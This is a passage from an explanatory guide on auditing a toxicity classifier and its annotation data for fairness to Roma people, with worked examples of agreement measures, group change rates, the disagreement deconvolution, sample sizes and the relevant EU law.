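The observed figure matches the expected one, so the problem is a shortage of Roma annotators. A much lower figure would suggest that the company was steering these comments away from them. Proportional recruitment wouldn't solve the problem, because a 10% share of the labels gives only 41% coverage. Reaching 90% by random assignment would require Roma annotators to supply 37% of the labels. Deliberately sending comments about Roma people to Roma annotators is cheaper.

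### Agreement without the annotator's own vote

An annotator's agreement score should leave out their own vote, which inflated the scores in the re-analysis by Prabhakaran and colleagues. This is established practice in other fields. For instance, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) predicts each participant's judgements from the average of the other participants' judgements.

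Suppose one annotator judged 100 of the site's comments, and the other four members of each panel voted as follows:

| The annotator's answer | Most of the other four said "harmful" | The other four split evenly | Most of the other four said "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmless | 4 | 6 | 60 |

If the annotator's own vote counts towards the aggregated label, it decides all 16 ties among the other four annotators. The annotator then matches the aggregated label on 84 of the 100 comments, for an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.59. Without that vote and without the ties, the annotator matches the majority of the other four on 68 of 84 comments, and kappa falls to 0.39. The auditor does this for every annotator and compares the groups' average scores. Dropping ties removes some of the comments that divided people most, so it helps to also report the average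 share of the other four who gave the same answer as the annotator.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends measuring annotator agreement with Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa when everyone judged every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when they didn't. It advises against percentage agreement, but the percentage is useful alongside the coefficient because kappa drops sharply when few items are harmful. In an extreme case from *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), two annotators agree on 99% of posts and have a kappa of 0.

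### How often the group's own vote would change the label

With 190 comments that mostly have a single Roma vote, the auditor can't tell what Roma annotators think as a group. Suppose the auditor therefore picks 100 comments about Roma people and asks 100 Roma annotators and 100 others to judge all of them. The results fall into three kinds (real comments would not sort themselves so neatly):

| Kind of comment | Number | Roma annotators who say "harmful" | Others who say "harmful" | Aggregated label in the dataset | Number the classifier flags |
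|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse | 20 | 90% | 90% | harmful | 18 |
| Coded remarks, such as "There goes the neighbourhood" | 20 | 80% | 30% | harmless | 2 |
| Ordinary remarks | 60 | 10% | 10% | harmless | 6 |

The change rate for a group is

(comments where the group's majority differs from the aggregated label) / (all comments).

The change rate here is 20%, and every change is from harmless to harmful. The auditor should also report the direction of the changes, because a group that wanted 20 comments restored would have the same change rate.

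Any new panel changes some labels by chance, so smaller samples need a control. If only five Roma annotators judged each comment, their majority would change 19 or 20 labels on average. A new panel of five other annotators would change about four. Only the difference between the two counts is evidence that Roma annotators judge differently.

### Agreement within and across groups

The GRASP framework, which Prabhakaran and colleagues applied to the DICES-350 conversations and to posts rated in 21 countries, asks whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. It usually measures both with the same kind of formula:

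agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

If a share p of a group calls a comment harmful, two randomly chosen members disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). For the Roma annotators, this averages 0.208 over the 100 comments. They say "harmful" 40% of the time overall, so the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and

agreement within the group = 1 − 0.208/0.48 ≈ 0.57.

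Agreement across groups is measured on pairs of one Roma annotator and one other annotator. If shares p and q of the two groups say "harmful", a pair disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This averages 0.268, against 0.46 expected by chance, so agreement across groups is 1 − 0.268/0.46 ≈ 0.42. GRASP defines the group association index as the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement across groups. It is 0.57/0.42 ≈ 1.36 for the Roma annotators and 1.10 for the others.

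GRASP's significance test shuffles the raters' demographic profiles but not their ratings, so each rater's habits and each item's difficulty stay intact. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result in the same direction as the observed one. At the usual 5% level, the test will therefore flag about 10% of the groups that have no distinct view, unless the p-value is doubled.

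The ratio becomes unstable when agreement is low. Raters over 50 from the Sinosphere had a ratio of 2.2, because their agreement was 0.137 among themselves and 0.061 with others. If their agreement with others had been 0.02 higher, the ratio would have been 1.7, and if it had been 0.02 lower, 3.3. The two agreement figures should therefore always appear beside the ratio.

GRASP also scores each trait, such as race or age, by the highest ratio among its groups, to help show which traits matter most in recruitment. This favours traits with many small groups, because small groups give noisy ratios and the highest of many noisy ratios tends to be large. Prabhakaran and colleagues also suggest, more usefully, that a broad pool of annotators should judge the same items early in a project, so that the builders can choose which groups to recruit for the rest of it.

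Later studies, including *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), have used the same measures on pictures from image generators. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found low agreement across demographic groups of crowd raters, but on average about four of five expert raters gave a picture the same rating.

Like apunim, these figures don't show who lost the vote, which is why the auditor also needs the change rate.

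### The classifier against each group's labels

The site's classifier agrees with the aggregated labels on 90 of the 100 comments. To measure how well it serves each group, the auditor averages, over all comments, the share of the group's members who agree with the classifier's decision. For the Roma annotators the three kinds of comment contribute

(18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.8 + 18 × 0.2) + (6 × 0.1 + 54 × 0.9) = 70.8,

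so the classifier agrees with the average Roma annotator on 71% of comments. For the others the figure is 79%. Since people within each group disagree, no classifier could reach 100%. One that always followed the Roma majority would score 88% with Roma annotators, and one that always followed the others' majority would score 86% with them. The classifier is therefore 17 points below the best possible score for Roma annotators and 7 below it for the others.

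Comparing a classifier with a group's average rating needs more care, because an average of few ratings is noisy and lowers the score. If a model's scores have a correlation r with the true average opinion, the correlation the auditor will see is

r × √(reliability of the average rating).

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this formula to ratings of how safe streets look. Even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only 0.37 when each picture has one rating, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. By the same calculation, two ratings would allow 0.49. A classifier that predicted both groups' opinions perfectly would therefore seem much worse for a group with two raters per item than for one with ten. The auditor should use equal numbers of raters from each group, discarding some of the larger group's ratings if necessary.

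### Missed harm and false alarms by target group

The next comparison needs comments about another group. Suppose the auditor adds 100 comments about the region's largest ethnic group. Its members and everyone else agree that 40 of them are harmful, and the classifier misses 4 of those and flags 3 of the other 60. For each target group the auditor calculates the false positive rate and the

missed-harm rate = (harmful comments not flagged) / (all harmful comments),

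then subtracts the largest group's rates from the Roma rates. The auditor should do this once with the aggregated labels and once with the labels that a majority of the target group would give:

| Labels that define harm | Measure | Comments about Roma people | Comments about the largest group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated labels | Missed harm | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0 |
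| Aggregated labels | False positives | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 5 |
| Target group's majority | Missed harm | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 40 |
| Target group's majority | False positives | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 5 |

The classifier protects both groups equally when measured against the aggregated labels, but it misses half the harm aimed at Roma people when measured against the groups' own labels. An auditor who had only the aggregated labels would have found nothing but a 5-point false positive gap.

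That gap of 5 points may be chance. With 60 harmless comments in each set, its standard error is 4.8 points, and it would take about 430 harmless comments per group to show that rates of 10% and 5% differ. Small samples also exaggerate gaps on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* shows with proofs and simulations that many common measures of differences between groups are statistically biased, meaning that they don't average out to the true value. If the true false positive rate were 10% for both groups, samples of 60 would still show a gap of about 4 points on average, in one direction or the other.

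### Confidence on disputed comments

A site that removes comments automatically when the classifier is confident, and sends the rest to moderators, depends on the classifier being less confident where people disagree. The measure is

overconfidence = (average confidence in the decision) − (share of people who agree with it),

which the auditor calculates only for disputed comments. Suppose the classifier is on average 85% confident in its decisions on the 20 coded remarks. Only 26% of Roma annotators' judgements and 66% of the others' agree with those decisions, so it is overconfident by 59 points for Roma annotators and by 19 for the others.

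With many comments, the auditor can also check whether the classifier's uncertainty rises with annotators' disagreement by calculating the correlation between the two, as *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) does. The comparison must include the disputed items, because dropping them makes any classifier look better. Dropping them also makes annotators seem to agree more. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) cites AffectNet, a collection of face photographs, whose builders reported much higher agreement about how pleasant an emotion was when they kept only the pictures that annotators had put in the same emotion category.

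### The disagreement deconvolution

Random mistakes among the annotators lower all these scores. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to remove the mistakes while keeping the real differences of opinion. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item again and again without remembering earlier answers. Their method compares the classifier with everyone's primary labels:

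1. Ask some annotators about the same item twice, and find the share r of repeated questions on which they contradict themselves.
2. Convert r into p_flip, the probability that any one answer differs from the person's primary label. Two answers to a yes-or-no question differ if exactly one of them is a flip, so r = 2 × p_flip × (1 − p_flip), which gives p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Remove the expected flips from each item's votes. If a share p of annotators said "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − p_flip) / (1 − 2 × p_flip), or 0 if that is negative.
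4. Draw at least ten labels per item at random from the corrected shares.
5. Compare the classifier's single decision with every drawn label, using any standard measure.

They applied it to 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw, in which annotators had answered about 100,000 repeated questions. Few items had enough repeats, so they pooled items on which a similar share of annotators had said "toxic". Where 55% to 60% had said "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p_flip 0.176. A comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten then has a corrected share of (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 65%. The paper's own example gives 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% discarded, which is about the same ratio of toxic to not toxic. For datasets without repeated questions, they predict each person's answers from those of similar annotators and treat the prediction errors as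 flips.

The paper's headline result is that AUC, the ranking score that Goyal and colleagues also used, falls from 0.95 to 0.73 on this task. These scores come from different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against aggregated labels, while 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. A real model that Gordon and colleagues tested fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and the share of toxic labels it caught fell from 83% to 50%.

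The imaginary classifier was 62.6% accurate at judging whether news articles were credible and 79.5% accurate at rating adult content. On two tasks with clearer answers, it was 91.1% accurate at recognising objects in pictures and 99.7% accurate at choosing the right meaning of a word. Measured against the raw votes, without correcting for flips, its accuracy on credibility was 49.1%, so the correction matters most where people often contradict themselves.

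The researchers validated the method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy, and 36% of the gap in AUC, between the uncorrected figure and the one based on those answers, so most of the error remained.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, asked people twice, two weeks apart, whether posts were offensive, and found that they changed 25.6% of their answers. This is fairly close to the 29.1% for disputed Jigsaw comments, because these posts had also divided earlier annotators. The paper's review of earlier studies found that people contradict themselves more as the interval grows, so repeats within one session may make p_flip too low.

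The imaginary classifier's score also has a weakness, because the same votes determine both its answers and the labels used to test it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by estimating the best possible score from half of each item's annotators and testing on the other half. If a classifier scores above that ceiling, the paper treats this as a sign of a calculation error or leaked test labels, never as superhuman performance.

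Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue from simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that agreement between pairs of annotators doesn't limit how well a model can perform, because a model can average out individual mistakes. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an automatic judge of images had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of four people, higher than any two of the four had with each other.

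A more serious fault for measuring group imbalance is that the deconvolution can remove a small group's judgement entirely. Suppose every Roma annotator finds a remark harmful and nobody else does. Roma annotators supply 2% of the labels, so 2% of the votes are "harmful". With a p_flip of 10%, the deconvolution corrects that share to 0, and a classifier that does not flag the remark gets a perfect score on it.

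The auditor should therefore run the method separately for each group. With a p_flip of 10% in both groups, the corrected share of "harmful" answers to the coded remarks rises from 80% to 87.5% for Roma annotators and falls from 30% to 25% for the others. The score of the site's classifier rises from 71% to 76% with Roma annotators and from 79% to 86% with the others. The gap between the groups widens from 8 points to 10 because random mistakes had hidden part of the difference.

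### How many people and how many comments

When an auditor recruits two groups of equal size to compare their average agreement scores, each needs twice as many people as a small group compared with an unlimited number of others, or about

2 × 7.85 × (σ / δ)²

people for an 80% chance of finding a gap of δ, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. With σ at 0.26, as in the sentiment dataset, a gap of 0.10 takes 106 people per group and a gap of 0.05 about 425.

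Estimating a group's opinion of one comment takes fewer raters. If the group is evenly divided, the standard error of its estimated share of "harmful" votes is 22 percentage points with five raters from the group, 11 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. Most datasets have three to five raters per comment, from all groups combined.

Counting ratings as if each came from a different person makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated a test to distinguish a model that matched human raters from a copy with 30% of its answers changed at random. With 5,000 ratings from DICES-350, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. On the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues,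 the test needed 500 ratings when the simulation drew new raters for every comment and 2,500 when it kept together batches of comments that the same people had rated.

An auditor can avoid the mistake by resampling annotators at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's labels together. In each round, the auditor also resamples the comments in the same way, then recalculates the gap. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is a reasonable range for the gap.

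Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, a test based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item to distinguish two models. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for translation, rating twice as many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating each document twice. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters, but in their results on the toxicity survey, one rating per comment was often the cheapest way to test accuracy.

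Whether an auditor needs more raters per comment or more comments depends on what is being measured. Measuring how a group divides over particular comments requires many raters for each one, while measuring a false positive gap requires many comments. Pandita and colleagues leave to future work how this balance shifts for demographic subgroups.

### Testing many groups at once

An audit that compares twenty groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference if no group really differs and the tests are independent. GRASP uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false. The correction sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 0.05/m, and treats that result and all those before it as significant.

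Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three groups pass. Without a correction, four would pass. The Bonferroni method compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only the first group passes. This method is better suited to accusing a company than to looking for groups worth studying.

Of the ratios that GRASP reported as significant for race and for race combined with gender in DICES-350, only the one for white men remains significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The low ratios for Asian and white women and the high ones for Latino raters and Black women do not. In the study of 21 countries, the ratios for North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa remain significant after correction. According to the paper's text, the ratio of 2.17 for people who identified as neither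 men nor women also does, but the paper's table marks it as significant only before correction.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) runs similar tests on many groups and does not correct for multiple comparisons, because it treats the tests as exploratory. That is reasonable if someone then repeats the promising comparisons on new raters.

No statistical correction can make up for having too few annotators from a group. DICES-350 was meant to balance races and age groups but included only two white Millennials. Multilevel models pull estimates for such small groups towards the overall average, so the estimates mostly reflect other people's opinions, as they do when groups are merged. The audit should list such a group as unmeasured until the auditor has recruited more of its members.

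### Carelessness or conviction

A dissenting label is stronger evidence of a distinct view if the annotator gives the same label when asked again. Dataset builders rarely check this. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own answers.

Their two-week experiment had 16 Americans label 50 items in each of four tasks. The share of answers that the participants repeated ranged from 69% for sentiment to 81% for deciding whether a word refers to something. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed reading the result together with agreement between people:

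| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers are stable | Different perspectives | Straightforward item |
| Each person's answers change | Ambiguous item or poor work | Shared errors, or values that changed over time |

The scheme is plausible, but the experiment did not confirm it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and their categories had no significant relation to the measured agreement. Their agreement with each other was also limited, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The test was small, but it suggests that the table is unreliable for single items.

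Comparing groups over many items is safer. On the news site, the auditor could collect votes that went against the aggregated label and ask the same people to label those items again two weeks later. Suppose Roma annotators repeat 170 of 200 such votes (85%) and other annotators repeat 110 of 200 (55%). Someone tossing a coin would repeat about half, so most of the Roma annotators' dissent is stable, while the others' dissent is hardly distinguishable from chance.

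The rating scale matters as well as the interval between repeats. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator relabelled 232 camera images for visibility after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. But of the 161 images that received a visibility label both times, 94% stayed within one step on the scale. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines delayed repeats with catch items, which are questions with obvious answers, such as whether two identical texts are alike. An annotator who fails the catch items is careless, however consistent their repeated labels are.

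The pattern of disagreement is another clue to its cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" at a steady rate, which the paper attributes to the indirect ways Setswana speakers criticise. In later batches they began to confuse all the labels with one another, a sign that they were no longer paying close attention.

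Annotators sometimes appear to disagree because they read a comment differently or because both answers could be right, rather than out of carelessness or conviction. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then explained why their answers differed, corrected errors and marked answers that could both be right. After this, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment.

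Missing answers can also be mistaken for disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* describes an annotator who chose a basic emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. It also reports that 3,411 of the 211,225 rows in GoEmotions, the emotion dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues re-analysed, mark a comment as too unclear to label. Treating those blanks as "no disgust" counts them as votes, though they make up only 1.6% of the rows and can't have changed the results much.

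Asking annotators the same question again doesn't show whether they understood the text, because someone who always mistakes a friendly phrase in African American English for an insult will repeat the mistake two weeks later. Asking annotators for their reasons, as *ToxiREX* did, is a better way to find such errors.

### What each level of data release allows

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the dataset's builders publish. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes the possibilities of the ones before it:

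| What the builders release | Example | What an auditor can add |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated labels only | The Founta dataset | How often comments about each group carry a harmful label; the classifier's errors against those labels |
| The share of votes for each label | The Davidson dataset | Which items divided the panel; accuracy and confidence on them |
| Each annotator's labels under an anonymous number | The Gab hate speech dataset | Agreement without the annotator's own vote; repeated questions; the deconvolution; resampling of people |
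| Each annotator's labels and demographics | The sentiment dataset | All the comparisons between groups, if enough members took part |

Anonymous annotator numbers let an auditor see which votes came from the same person. In GoEmotions, some annotators mark many more emotions per comment than others. Without the numbers, an auditor would see that the votes differ but could not trace the difference to strict and generous annotators.

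Documentation can partly replace the fourth level. Prabhakaran and colleagues ask builders to describe, in a datasheet or data statement, how they recruited and selected annotators, assigned items and tried to ensure diversity. A total such as "16 of 400 annotators were Roma" lets an outsider calculate the representation ratio and the expected coverage without seeing any individual's profile. The records should also include the exact form annotators saw, the number who failed quality checks in each group, and how blanks and ties were treated. Nobody can reconstruct any of this from the labels. But documentation can't show whether a group was outvoted, so a company that won't publish profiles could publish the change rate for each group instead.

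### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, comes closest to making such checks a duty. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and their data management must cover annotation and aggregation. The article doesn't require the annotators to be representative. A company could meet the representativeness requirement with a balanced set of comments labelled by hardly anyone from the targeted groups, although the duty to look for bias might still expose the problem.

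These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 10 will therefore cover a program that ranks job applicants, but not the news site's classifier, because ordinary content moderation is not on the list.

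The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. They don't have to do so by dialect or target group, and Romani is not an official EU language.

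The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, limits how an auditor can collect annotators' profiles. It gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, which companies may process only on limited grounds, such as a person's explicit consent. An auditor who relies on consent and needs 106 Roma annotators has to find 106 who agree to have their ethnicity recorded.
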